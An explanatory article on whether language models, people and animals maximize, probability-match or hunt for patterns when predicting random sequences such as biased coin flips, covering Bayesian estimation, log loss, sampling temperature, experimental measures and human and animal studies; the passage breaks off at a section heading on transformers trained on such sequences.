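# Do language models maximize or hunt for patterns when they predict random sequences?

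## What are maximizing, matching and pattern hunting?

Maximizing, probability matching and pattern hunting are strategies for predicting the next outcome of a random sequence, such as a series of coin flips. Psychologists have long studied which of them people and animals use. The question also applies to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because a model that has learned to predict text will also predict the next flip when given a list of flips.

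The usual set-up is a guessing game with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Before each flip, a player guesses heads or tails, and earns a point for a correct guess. The flips form a Bernoulli sequence, which means that each flip has two possible outcomes, no flip affects any other, and the probability of heads stays the same.

If a coin lands heads on 70% of flips, maximizing means guessing heads every time, which is right 70% of the time. Matching means guessing heads on about 70% of flips and tails on the other 30%. The guess and the coin are then both heads on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of flips and both tails on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so matching is right only 58% of the time, yet people often do it. Koehler and James (2014), in *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow*, do the same calculation for a game with green and red lights, and note that every guess at the rarer colour swaps a 70% chance of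 payment for a 30% one.

A pattern hunter bases each guess on the order of past flips. They may guess tails after two heads because tails seems due, or expect head-head-tail to come up again because it has already come up three times. No such rule helps with this coin. A player who guesses heads on a share q of flips is right with probability 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q, so the expected score depends only on how often the player guesses heads. The rule "tails after two heads, otherwise heads" guesses heads 51% of the time and scores 50.4%. The rule "repeat the last outcome" guesses heads 70% of the time and scores 58%, the same as the matcher. Counting guesses and points therefore can't distinguish a matcher from this kind of pattern hunter.

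Tracking the order of past outcomes improves predictions when that order carries information. In a Markov chain of order k, the chances of the next outcome depend only on the last k outcomes. Suppose that in a chain of order 1, heads follows heads 85% of the time and follows tails 35% of the time. The long-run share of heads is again 70%, but a player who repeats the last outcome is right on 79% of flips (0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.65), while one who always guesses heads is right on 70%. Sensitivity to order is therefore not a mistake in itself, and the term pattern hunting applies only to predictions that depend on the order of past outcomes more than the evidence for such dependence warrants.

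### Estimating the bias from the flips

Usually nobody tells the player the coin's bias, and the flips are the only evidence about it. Suppose k of the first n flips were heads, and the player began with no view about the bias θ, so that every value between 0 and 1 was equally plausible. This starting point is the uniform prior. By Bayes' rule, the plausibility of each θ after the flips is proportional to the probability that this θ gave to the observed flips, θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The chance of heads on the next flip is the average of θ under these new weights, which is one integral over the range 0 to 1 divided by another:

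∫ θᵏ⁺¹(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dθ ÷ ∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dθ

The top integral equals (k+1)!(n−k)!/(n+2)! and the bottom one k!(n−k)!/(n+1)!. Nearly everything cancels, and what remains is (k+1)/(n+2).

Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced this formula in the 18th century. It is called the add-one rule because it adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the record. Seven heads in ten flips give 8/12, about 0.67, which is a little closer to one half than the raw share of 0.70. Seventy heads in a hundred flips give 71/102, or 0.696, because the prior hardly matters with that many flips.

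The rule is exact only under the uniform prior. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, also use a similar rule that adds half a head and half a tail to the counts, which gives 7.5/11, or 0.68, for the same ten flips. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.68 has made no error, and an experiment with few flips can't count differences as errors when they are no larger than those between sensible priors. The raw share of heads does worse than either rule at the start, because after a single flip that lands heads, it gives tails a probability of zero.

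The formula uses only k and n. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Same Answer, Different Future* that the counts are a sufficient statistic for an ideal observer, so a full record of the flips and a summary of its counts provide the same evidence. The estimate alone does not show how much evidence there was. One head in two flips and twenty heads in forty both give 0.5, but one more head raises the first estimate to 0.60 and the second to just 0.51.

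### Why a language model complicates the question

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, and a separate step then picks one. If the text is a list of coin flips, the next-token probabilities for "heads" and "tails" shift as the list grows, although the model's weights (the numbers set during training) stay the same. This adjustment from the prompt alone is called in-context learning.

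Developers train the model with log loss, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. On the 70% coin, a model that gives heads probability q has an average penalty of −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q) per flip, which is smallest at q = 0.7. With logarithms to base 2, the average penalty is 0.88 bits per flip at q = 0.7, 1.00 at 0.5, 1.10 at 0.9 and 2.00 at 0.99. If the model gives heads probability 1, the penalty is infinite the first time tails comes up. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score strictly proper when, as here, reporting the true distribution is the only policy that gives the best expected score. If the score instead counts correct guesses, the best guess is heads whether the coin's probability of heads is 0.51 or 0.99.

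So log loss does not reward a model for putting more than 0.7 on heads. A model that had learned the coin perfectly would output 0.7, and any further preference for heads would come from the step that picks the token. Temperature (T) controls that step, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 0, it always picks the most likely token. A model that puts exactly 0.7 on heads would guess as follows:

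| Temperature | Guesses that are heads | Guesses that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 64% |
| 1 | 70% | 58% |
| 2 | 60% | 54% |

Someone who saw only this model's guesses would call it a maximizer at temperature 0 and a matcher at temperature 1, even though its estimate of the coin is the same at both temperatures. *Neural Implementation of Probabilistic Models of Cognition* (2015) likewise notes that a learner with a sense of the distribution can either choose the most probable outcome or sample outcomes in proportion to their probabilities.

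Real models do not always assign the likelier answer a probability of 0.7 when asked to sample it at that rate, and raising the temperature then helps little. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to draw one of two answers with chances of 70% and 30%. At temperature 1, it gave the likelier answer in all 200 calls. When asked to describe the distribution instead, it returned 0.70 and 0.30. On some of their targets, the log-odds between the top two tokens exceeded 14, while a 70/30 split requires 0.85. Getting that split would take a temperature near 17, but the interface allowed at most 2.

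Sometimes a model favors the less likely outcome. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a small Qwen model that a coin lands heads with probability 0.005, and the model gave heads a probability of 0.678. No temperature setting would have brought that below one half, because temperature can flatten a preference but not reverse it.

Both results come from chat models, which have had further training to follow instructions, while a base model has learned only to predict text. Jang and colleagues compared the two kinds in three model families, sampling from five stated distributions. In each family, the chat model was on average further from the targets. Results on the 70/30 target alone were mixed. The chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B missed by 0.30, the error of a model that always gives the likelier answer, but the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B missed by only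 0.02, less than its base model.

Researchers disagree about whether a lopsided output from a chat model is a fault. Wagner and Abend (2026) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that it often is not. Pretraining fits the model to a distribution, but later training rewards single responses, and the most rewarded response to "predict the next flip" is always the likelier side. On their view, a probability near 1 on heads in reply to such a question is a decision, which some researchers have mistaken for an overconfident estimate of the coin's probabilities. That seems right for requests to predict. The argument is weaker when the prompt asks for a random draw at 70/30, because no single answer is then the accurate one, and always giving the same answer fails the instruction. Wagner and Abend would have the model state the probabilities in words in that case too.

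### What an experiment can measure

An experimenter can read the probability a model assigns, collect a sequence it generates, or ask it for a choice.

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and looked up the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" as the next word. Most models also gave some probability to other words, so the researchers divided each of the two probabilities by their sum, which turns 0.35 and 0.15 into 0.7 and 0.3. An earlier approach exponentiated the probabilities before rescaling them, which can hide a model's preference. With raw values of 0.007 and 0.003, it gives almost exactly 50/50, while dividing by the sum gives 70/30.

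This measure comes closest to the estimate itself. One reading gives the number without sampling noise, and the experimenter can repeat it after every flip. But it requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. It also means little if "heads" and "tails" together hold only a small share of the total probability. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) points out a further problem with models that write out their reasoning first: the reasoning may already contain an answer, and the probabilities after it then reflect that answer.

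A model can also give estimates other than the probability it assigns to the next flip. Li and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B records of 64 flips with different shares of heads. The probability it assigned to heads on the next flip moved by 0.74 for each unit of change in that share. Its answer to a question about the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses, converted to a proportion, moved by only 0.02. A statement that the model "has learned the bias" therefore needs to specify how the learning was measured.

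To study generated sequences, an experimenter needs only the model's text. The experimenter can make many separate calls, each starting from the same prompt, and count the heads. With 200 calls and a true probability of 0.7, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, which is good enough for most purposes. The model can also write one long sequence, but then each flip becomes part of the context for the next, so the flips are not independent draws from one estimate.

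A sequence can have the right share of heads without having a random order. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six models make ten consecutive choices between two letters. The models were told to choose each letter with probability one half and could see their earlier choices. Five of the six came within five percentage points of an even split, but they did so by switching letters in 80 to 99% of consecutive decisions, whereas independent draws would switch in half. All 48 of one model's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, while chance would produce about 12 such sequences. A generated sequence therefore shows how a model imitates randomness but not how it would bet. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a sequence with 70% heads simulates it well but would be a poor set of guesses.

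Asking a model to choose heads or tails is the measure that corresponds to the guessing game. The prompt shows the flips, states that correct predictions count, and asks for a choice. Maximizing and matching have their proper meaning only in this measure, because the others have no score that favours one over the other. But the choice reveals little about the model's estimate, since a model that gives heads a probability of 0.51 and one that gives it 0.99 both choose heads.

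Wording can also change the task without anyone noticing. In part of Foster's experiment, models were told to choose one letter with a stated probability, and when the chances were unequal, most of them nearly always chose the likelier letter. This resembles maximizing, but the models had no flip to predict and no point to win, so it is evidence about following an instruction to randomize. The options also need to be shuffled, because their order can affect the choice. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was told to choose a particular letter with a probability of one half, it did so in 51% of replies on average, which looks like a fair coin, but the rate was 35% when that letter was listed first and 67% when it was listed second.

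### The equal-counts test

Ten flips with seven heads can come in 120 orders, all equally likely in a Bernoulli sequence. An experimenter can therefore test for pattern hunting by changing the order of the flips, keeping the counts fixed, and comparing the predictions. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) provides the formal basis for this test, which is that independent draws from one source are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering has the same joint probability. A coherent predictor for exchangeable data must give the same prediction however the earlier draws are reordered.

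The table applies three predictors to three records with seven heads each. One predictor uses the add-one rule. Another uses the same rule with a recency bias, discounting all earlier evidence by 10% with each new flip. The third applies the add-one rule only to the flips that followed earlier occurrences of the latest two outcomes. Some language models have a component called an induction head that does something similar.

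| Record | Add-one rule | With recency | After the same two outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTTHHHHHHH | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| HHHHHHHTTT | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| HHTHHTHHTH | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

A predictor that expects streaks to break would move in the opposite direction on the top two records. What an experimenter can learn depends on which orders they test. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) applies 50 random permutations to the earlier trials in each case and measures the size of the order effect by how much the predictions vary. Finding the effect's direction requires sorting the records by how they end. Distinguishing recency from pattern matching requires a record like the last in the table, where the recent flips are typical but the arrangement is not.

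The test works best on the probabilities a model assigns. At temperature 0, the recency predictor would choose heads after all three records, so its choices would not reveal its bias. With 20 sampled guesses per record, the gap between 0.77 and 0.58 would be not much larger than its standard error.

Researchers disagree about what a failed test implies. Falck and colleagues treat dependence on order as proof that a model is not doing Bayesian inference. Chlon and colleagues accept this for exact inference but object that log loss depends only on the probabilities the model gave for the sequence in the order that occurred. A model can therefore fail the equal-counts test and still predict nearly as well as the ideal observer, so they propose measuring how many bits the order effects add to the log loss.

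A failure can even be reasonable if the model has grounds to doubt that the flips are independent. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 1% chance that the source just repeats head-head-tail, and otherwise believes it is a coin of unknown bias. The repeating source would produce HHTHHTHHTH with certainty, while the coin, averaged over all biases, would produce it with probability 1 in 1,320. After seeing those ten flips, the observer should be 93% sure that the source is repeating and predict heads with probability 0.98. If the observer had started with a suspicion of one in ten thousand, those figures would be 12% and 0.71. In both cases, the observer responds to the order of the flips by following Bayes' rule. A response to order therefore counts as pattern hunting only when the prompt makes clear that the flips are independent.

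## What do people and animals do with random sequences, and why?

In the standard probability-learning task, a participant predicts which of two lights will come on, sees which one did, and repeats this for several hundred trials. The computer draws each outcome independently and never changes the two probabilities, but participants usually don't know this. A participant who matches their predictions to these probabilities may understand that the outcomes are random but predict them poorly, or may suspect a pattern and try to find it. Much of the dispute about matching is over which of these explanations is right.

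### How people choose

*The Effects of Heuristics and Apophenia on Probabilistic Choice* (Ellerby and Tunney, 2017) reports a typical version of the experiment, in which 120 people each predicted 420 times whether a blue or a yellow bulb would light up. One colour had a probability of 0.7, and each correct prediction earned 2 pence. On average, maximizing would earn £5.88, matching £4.87 and random guessing £4.20. A matcher therefore misses out on 60% of the extra money that maximizing would earn over random guessing.

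At the University of São Paulo, 84 young adults predicted 300 times whether a ball would appear on the left or the right, again with a 70/30 split. At first they chose the two sides about equally, but they soon moved towards the likelier side and chose it on 77% of the last 100 trials. At that rate, the formula 0.3 + 0.4q gives 61% correct predictions. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* uses the term "over-matching" for choice rates between matching and maximizing.

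An average like this may not describe any individual. A group with one maximizer for every three strict matchers would also average about 77%. In São Paulo, the standard deviation between people was 10 percentage points, and other experiments have found distinct clusters. In *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, Koehler and James (2009) either told students that 40 random draws from a bag had produced 30 green marbles and 10 red ones, or showed them the draws. They then paid the students 50 cents for each correct guess about 20 more draws. Of the 102 students in the analysis, 46 guessed green at exactly the rate they believed it occurred, and 14 guessed green every time.

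Maximizers can also outnumber matchers. In their 2014 review, Koehler and James describe a game with ten pairs of cups. One cup in each pair hid a dollar coin, and a roll of a ten-sided die with seven green faces and three red ones decided which. The most common response was to guess green all ten times (maximizing), and the second most common was to guess green seven times (matching).

Few people maximize when they have to learn the probabilities from outcomes alone. In *Maximizing as satisficing* (2020), Schulze, Gaissmaier and Newell had 81 people work alone on a task in which one outcome had a probability of 0.67. They then sorted these people at random into 27 trios and picked the best performer in each. Only eight of those 27 top performers chose the more likely outcome at least 95% of the time over the last 96 of 288 random trials. Another 81 people decided together in groups of three,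 and nine of the 27 groups did the same.

### What pay, practice and feedback change

Ellerby and Tunney list several experiments in which higher pay for correct predictions reduced the number of matchers. Practice also reduces matching, but slowly. Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy (2002), whose results Koehler and James review, counted participants as maximizers if they predicted the more likely outcome at least 50 times in a row. Six of 16 participants did so in an experiment with 300 trials, and 8 of 12 did in an experiment with 1,800. After every 50 trials, participants saw their score next to what an optimal strategy would have earned. The other four participants in the longer experiment saw 36 such comparisons without ever settling on that strategy. With so few participants, the experiments give only a rough idea of how much practice helps.

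Newell and Rakow (2007), also in that review, told participants the probabilities before the first prediction, so the outcomes gave them no new information. Participants who saw the outcomes still shifted further towards maximizing than those who did not. In other experiments, people who watched outcomes without making predictions did not improve. Koehler and James suggest simple reinforcement as one possible explanation. Predicting the more likely outcome is rewarded more often, which makes people more inclined to predict it again.

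Poor knowledge of the odds does not explain most of the shortfall. Ellerby and Tunney told half of their participants the probabilities, and this half chose the likelier colour more often from the start. The difference persisted in the last third of the task, after everyone had seen about 280 outcomes. Yet the two groups gave similar estimates of the likelier colour's probability at the end, averaging 69 to 73% among people who had learned from experience and about 69% among those who had been told. The average estimate in the marble experiment was similar, at 70%, and the true share was 75%. A person's choices are therefore as poor a guide to what the person has learned about a coin as a model's sampled guesses are to its probabilities.

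### Which animals maximize?

How people and animals respond to random sequences depends on the species and on how the experimenter delivers rewards. On a ratio schedule, each response to an option has a fixed chance of being rewarded, as in the coin game. On an interval schedule, a reward becomes available after a random delay and stays available until the animal collects it, so an option is more likely to yield a reward the longer the animal has gone without choosing it.

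In 1939, Egon Brunswik published the first recorded case of probability matching, in an experiment with rats. According to Ellerby and Tunney, he used ratio schedules. But Herrnstein and Loveland reported in 1975 that pigeons on ratio schedules learned to come close to maximizing. On interval schedules, animals consistently divide their choices in proportion to the rewards they have obtained from each option. This is called the matching law.

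The matching law sounds like probability matching, but on a ratio schedule it predicts maximizing. Suppose an animal chooses a 70% option on a share q of trials and a 30% option on the rest. Its rewards from the better option are then proportional to 0.7q, and its rewards from the other to 0.3(1 − q). If its share of choices equals its share of rewards,

q = 0.7q ÷ (0.7q + 0.3(1 − q))

and the only solutions are q = 0 and q = 1. An animal that chose the better option 70% of the time would get 84% of its rewards there, and would have to shift towards it until it chose nothing else. So a pigeon that maximizes on a ratio schedule and matches on an interval schedule may be following one rule in both.

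Monkeys' choices also depend on the procedure. Wilson (1960) reported that monkeys maximized in a two-choice experiment. In Sugrue, Corrado and Newsome (2004), rhesus monkeys matched their choices to the ratio of rewards in a task where uncollected rewards stayed in place. *Rational After All*, which compares humans and monkeys, notes that researchers long considered matching characteristic of primates. The title of *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy in human and non-human primates* states the opposite conclusion.

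*Probability-Matching in the Fish* (Behrend and Bitterman, 1961) is the classic report that fish match. The evidence for bees is less direct. In *How honey bees make fast and accurate decisions*, 20 bees encountered stimuli that had brought a reward on about a third of earlier visits and a punishment on the rest. The bees rejected these stimuli more often than they accepted them, and the researchers thought matching was the most likely reason. But the bees were deciding whether to accept a single stimulus, and any animal that grows more cautious as punishments become more frequent would behave similarly.

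Some reports of matching concern a different rule. *Collective Animal Behavior from Bayesian Estimation and Probability Matching* reports matching in many species, "from insects to humans", but defines it as choosing each option with the probability that it is the best one. After seven heads in ten flips, an observer with a uniform prior should be 89% sure that heads is more likely than tails, and under this rule would guess heads 89% of the time. After seventy heads in a hundred, the observer would guess heads more than 99.9% of the time. An animal that follows this rule becomes a maximizer as its evidence grows, whereas a person who matches outcome frequencies keeps guessing heads 70% of the time.

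Young children also maximize more than older ones. Ellerby and Tunney cite a 1960 experiment by Jones and Liverant in which children aged 4 to 6 maximized more than children aged 9 to 11, who tended to match. Small children and pigeons probably don't work out expected payoffs. Maximizing can therefore arise without insight into randomness, and its absence in adults needs explaining.

### Do people match because they look for patterns?

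If a sequence repeats a fixed pattern in which two thirds of the outcomes are red, someone who has learned the pattern predicts red two thirds of the time and is always right. According to the pattern-search account, people who match are trying to do the same with a sequence that has no pattern.

Gaissmaier and Schooler (2008), in *The smart potential behind probability matching*, tested the idea by following a random sequence with a patterned one. People who had matched in the random half were more likely than those who had maximized to find the pattern later. But the researchers did not think all matching came from pattern search. Some participants seemed to use win-stay, lose-shift, which means repeating a prediction after a success and changing it after a failure. With two outcomes, this means always predicting the last outcome, which produces matching without any search for patterns.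 In one of their two experiments, the people who used this strategy had low working memory capacity.

The retest by Schulze, Gaissmaier and Newell gave weaker support. Its patterned half repeated a sequence of 12 outcomes 24 times. Participants who had matched more closely in the random half found the pattern slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. The best pattern finders were mostly people who had chosen the likelier outcome on 70 to 90% of random trials, more often than strict matching would produce. Choices in the random half accounted for only about 9% of the variation in accuracy on the pattern.

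In their recorded discussions, all 27 groups analysed the outcomes for structure, and 25 said outright that there might be a pattern. Nineteen made at least one remark based on the gambler's fallacy, the belief that an outcome becomes due after a long absence. Only one group proposed matching its predictions to the observed frequencies. Searching for patterns was reasonable, since nobody had told the groups that half the task was random. They still maximized as well as the best individuals.

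Experiments that interfere with the search for patterns offer better evidence about causes. Wolford and colleagues (2004) gave participants a second task to do at the same time and found less matching, possibly because the second task kept them from looking for patterns. Otto, Taylor and Markman (2011) tried to replicate the result and found no such difference. Koehler and James add that even a reliable effect would be hard to interpret, because matching itself takes effort. A matcher must keep track of how often they have made each guess, while a maximizer only has to press the same key. A second task might therefore discourage matching whatever had led people to match.

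Wolford and colleagues also made the outcomes alternate more often than they would by chance. People tend to think such sequences look more random, although they are less random, and participants did maximize more. Koehler and James consider this the strongest evidence for pattern search, because the experimenters controlled the cause. But with more alternation, predicting that the last outcome will repeat also fails more often, so people who relied on win-stay, lose-shift would have had a reason to abandon it even if they had no opinion about randomness.

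### Matching where no pattern could help

Koehler and James's marble experiment included a condition in which students could not use a pattern. Half of the students saw the 40 draws one at a time, and the other half received only the totals. Half also made 20 separate guesses, while the others only stated how many times they would guess green, which gave four conditions. Students who received totals and answered with totals could not see the order of the draws or choose the order of their guesses. If people matched only when a pattern might help, matching should have been rarer in that condition, but its frequency did not differ significantly across the four conditions. In a replication that analyzed 121 students, strict matching was most common among those who received and gave only totals.

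Koehler and James call their alternative explanation expectation matching. Someone who hears that green has a 70% chance expects seven greens in ten draws. That expectation is correct and comes to mind at once, but people then also use it as the number of times to guess green. In the marble experiment, 18 of the 46 strict matchers later ranked maximizing above matching when they saw both strategies described, while only one of the 14 maximizers ranked matching higher. Many matchers, then, seem not to have thought of the better strategy. But most matchers did not prefer it even after seeing it described, so failing to think of it cannot be the whole explanation.

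The account also predicts that people will match less when they do not think of the outcomes as a series. James and Koehler tested this in 2011 by having participants predict the results of ten games, each with 70/30 odds. Some played one game ten times, and others played ten different games, such as spinning a wheel or drawing a ball. Strict matching fell from 38% of participants with the repeated game to 3% with the different games, and strict maximizing rose from 44% to 70%. The odds were the same for both groups, so this difference is hard to explain if people match only because they can't work out the best bet.

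Reflection also helps people maximize. In the cups game, people who did better on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers chose the likelier colour more often, with a correlation of 0.40. Kogler and Kühberger (2007) presented a card-guessing task to some participants as a lottery and to others as a test of statistical skill, with advice to reconsider their answers. The rate of maximizing was 15% in the lottery version and 43% in the test version.

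Most of this evidence comes from games in which participants knew the odds and got no feedback between guesses, so it may not apply well to people who have to discover the odds over hundreds of trials. Ellerby and Tunney used a task closer to the standard one. They told half of their participants that the sequence contained no patterns and that the outcomes did not depend on their choices, but this had no significant effect on how often people chose the more likely colour. In a second experiment, they hid the individual outcomes and reported only a score after every ten predictions, which also had no significant effect. People's stated belief in a pattern did not predict their choices, but people who reported using strategy over intuition maximized more.

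These results count against pattern search, but the instruction meant to reduce belief in patterns did not do so. On a scale from 1 to 5, average agreement that there had been a pattern was between 2.0 and 2.6 with or without the instruction. The test therefore can't show what would happen if people stopped believing in patterns. People also gave this rating only once, at the end, so it is a crude record of the hunches they tried over 420 trials.

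The instruction reduced pattern hunting, in the sense that people's predictions depended less on the latest outcome, but it did not reduce matching, since they still chose the rarer colour about as often. Ellerby and Tunney counted how many choices agreed with win-stay, lose-shift and subtracted the number expected from each person's overall preference for the likelier colour. The subtraction is needed because a maximizer at 70/30 agrees with the rule 70% of the time without using it, and a matcher who ignores order agrees 58% of the time. Among people who had to learn the odds, the excess was 6.2 percentage points without the instruction and 3.1 points with it. Among people who knew the odds, it fell from 2.7 points to 0.6.

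The São Paulo data show why this correction is needed. In the last 100 trials, 65% of predictions repeated the previous outcome. Someone who chose the likelier side 77% of the time, regardless of order, would repeat the previous outcome on 61% of trials, so the 65% figure is weak evidence that win-stay, lose-shift was widespread.

### Small samples, recency and exploration

People can also match without intending to, if they rely on only a few past outcomes. Suppose someone recalls a small sample and predicts whichever outcome was more frequent in it. If the two outcomes occur 70% and 30% of the time, that person will predict the likelier one 70% of the time with a sample of one, 78% with three, 84% with five and 90% with nine. The average in São Paulo was about the same as the figure for samples of three.

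Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev (2015), in *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning*, attribute such small samples to a search for patterns. They propose that people look back to earlier times when the same sequence of outcomes had just occurred, and choose what worked best then. Five binary outcomes can form 32 sequences, so after 100 trials a given sequence has occurred only about three times on average. People who compare longer sequences have even fewer past cases to draw on. If so, searching for patterns could cause matching even when people don't believe they have found one.

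Plonsky and colleagues drew their evidence from repeated choices between a sure payoff of zero and a gamble that won with probability 0.9 and lost with probability 0.1. After a loss, people took the gamble more often than usual for several trials, then less often than usual. The researchers named this the wavy recency effect. If people simply gave recent outcomes more weight, they would avoid the gamble just after a loss and then gradually return to it. In the researchers' model, a loss affects a choice only when the outcomes that came before the loss occur again in the same order, which delays the reaction.

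To reproduce the wave, they used a model that compared runs of 14 outcomes. There are 16,384 such runs, and participants had only 100 trials. People can hold about four items in working memory, so participants probably did not compare runs that long. The gambler's fallacy is a simpler explanation. Just after a loss, people think another is unlikely, and as time passes they grow nervous that one is due. In São Paulo, a similar wave appeared in the first 100 trials. It dipped four trials after the rarer outcome, about when someone who expected that outcome at regular intervals would predict it again. The wave had disappeared by the last 100 trials.

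The São Paulo researchers then estimated how much each habit cost. Their model stored a separate value for each option after every possible run of the last k outcomes. Other settings controlled how fast memories faded, how much extra weight recent outcomes received, and how randomly the learner chose when the two options had similar values. It predicted people's choices better than a model without pattern search and better than one that used win-stay, lose-shift. By its estimate, 85% of participants tracked patterns, almost all of them with runs of one or two outcomes. The researchers next simulated the same participants with one habit removed at a time:

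| Simulated participants | Choices of the likelier side, last 100 trials |
|---|---|
| With all habits | 76% |
| Without pattern search | 82% |
| Without recency | 89% |
| Without exploration | 94% |

Most people seemed to look for patterns, but this hurt their performance less than the other habits did. In a random sequence, the more likely option stays more likely after every run of outcomes. In the model, a learner that tracks short runs, forgets nothing and always takes the option with the higher value will therefore end up maximizing, only later than one that ignores order. Pattern search does lasting harm when the learner also forgets, because each run comes up too rarely to keep the learner's memory of it fresh.

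The figure for exploration needs more caution. The task revealed the right answer after every trial, so nobody had to try the rarer side to learn about it. In the model, "exploration" covers every choice that pattern search, recency and forgetting leave unexplained. A participant who guessed the rarer side to test a sudden hunch about a pattern would count as exploring. The analysis suggests that tracking the last one or two outcomes reduced people's accuracy only a little, but part of the larger reduction attributed to exploration may come from a less orderly kind of pattern search.

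More recent evidence favours a link between matching and the ability to find patterns. Schulze, Plonsky and Teodorescu (2023), in *Cognitive limitation or sophistication?*, gave people several kinds of choice task and a set of ability tests. People who matched or showed wavy recency when there was no pattern were better at identifying real patterns. They found no credible association between these behaviours and thinking style, intelligence or memory capacity. This conflicts with the cups game, in which reflective people maximized more. The tasks may explain the difference, because participants in the cups game knew the odds and only had to work out a bet, while those in the 2023 experiments learned from experience.

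Researchers agree that people often fail to maximize even when they estimate the odds well, that practice with feedback brings them closer to maximizing, and that different people use different strategies. They disagree about whether looking for patterns causes matching or only accompanies it. Koehler and James suggest that matching may instead cause people to look for patterns. Someone who has decided to guess red three times in ten must still decide when to guess it, and may start looking for a pattern to help them choose.

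### When would matching make sense?

Looking for patterns can be worth losing some points if patterns are common. In Schulze, Gaissmaier and Newell's task, the more common outcome came up two thirds of the time. Maximizing was right on 67% of trials, matching was right on 56% if the sequence was random, and someone who knew the pattern could be right on every trial. If people had to match in order to find a pattern, they would score 11 percentage points lower than by maximizing when there was no pattern, and 33 points higher once they found one. Ignoring the time spent searching, looking for a pattern would raise the expected score if the chance of finding one was above 25%. In the patterned half of the task, seven of the 27 groups settled on predicting the more common outcome and so missed the chance of a perfect score.

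But players in these experiments don't need to match to find a pattern. Koehler and James point out that a player can keep predicting the likelier outcome while watching for regularities, and change only after finding one. The screen shows the same outcomes whatever the player predicts. Matching is easier to defend outside the laboratory, where an animal often has to visit a place to find out what is there. *Behavioural Correlate of Choice Confidence in a Discrete Trial Paradigm* notes that sampling the poorer option also matters when the odds may change.

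Matching can also yield more rewards than always choosing the better option when rewards remain available until collected. Suppose a reward appears with probability 0.7 per trial at one site and 0.3 at another, and each site holds at most one reward at a time. An animal that always visits the better site finds a reward on 70% of trials. If it visits the poorer site on every fourth trial, the chance that a reward is waiting there is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, and its overall rate rises to 77%. Its choices then split 75/25, close to the 70/30 split of exact matching.

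*Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task* (Ellerby and Tunney, 2019) gives an example in which uncollected food piles up without limit. One area of forest produces seven items a day and another produces three. A forager can visit one area a day and take at most ten items. The best routine settles into seven visits to the richer area for every three to the poorer one. It brings in ten items a day, compared with seven for a forager that never leaves the richer area.

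Competitors have a similar effect. If seven food items appear each day at one site and three at another, ten animals that all feed at the richer site get 0.7 items each, and one that moves alone to the poorer site gets three. Once seven animals are at the richer site and three at the poorer, each gets one item and none can gain by moving. Biologists call this the ideal free distribution, and they have observed something close to it in mallards, cranes, guppies and bumblebees, among others. However, the same seven animals could stay at the richer site every day, so matching by a group does not show that any individual matches.

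In *Of matchers and maximizers*, Schulze, van Ravenzwaaij and Newell (2015) set up competitive tasks that favoured either matching or maximizing, and participants learned to use whichever strategy was rewarded. In Ellerby and Tunney's foraging experiment, 60 people chose between two patches of woodland where uncollected rewards accumulated. Those who relied on intuition and those who relied on strategy chose in similar ways, whereas in the standard task the strategic participants had maximized more. Ellerby and Tunney suggest that natural selection favoured an instinct to spread choices, which people now carry over to games with fixed odds. The result fits that idea, but it shows only that intuition does well in one foraging game. A habit learned in childhood would fit the result equally well.

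None of this makes matching a good strategy for someone who knows that the outcomes are independent and that nobody else is competing for them. Koehler and James told their students that every marble was drawn from the bag at random and then put back, and matching was still the most common response. A defender of matching can reply that people don't quite believe such statements. Two older experiments, by Rubinstein in 1959 and by Peterson and Ulehla in 1965, support this. They used cards and dice to make the randomness obvious, and participants maximized more.

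## How does a transformer learn to predict coin flips and Markov chains?

To study how a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) learns to predict random sequences, researchers train small transformers from scratch only on such sequences. They draw new probabilities for each training sequence, so one sequence may come from a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and the next from one that lands heads 12% of the time. The weights can't store a new coin's bias in advance, so to predict well, the model must learn a method for estimating the bias from the flips. Because the researchers chose the distribution of biases, they can also calculate the best possible prediction after each flip and compare the model's prediction with it.

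A model can also memorize the sources if the training data reuse a fixed set of them, but not if every sequence has new parameters. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) uses four algorithms to describe how transformers trained on Markov chains behave. Two of them work out which memorized chain produced the sequence, and the other two allow for chains the model has never seen. Within each group, one algorithm uses the frequencies of single symbols and the other uses the frequencies of pairs.

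### Learning a coin's bias

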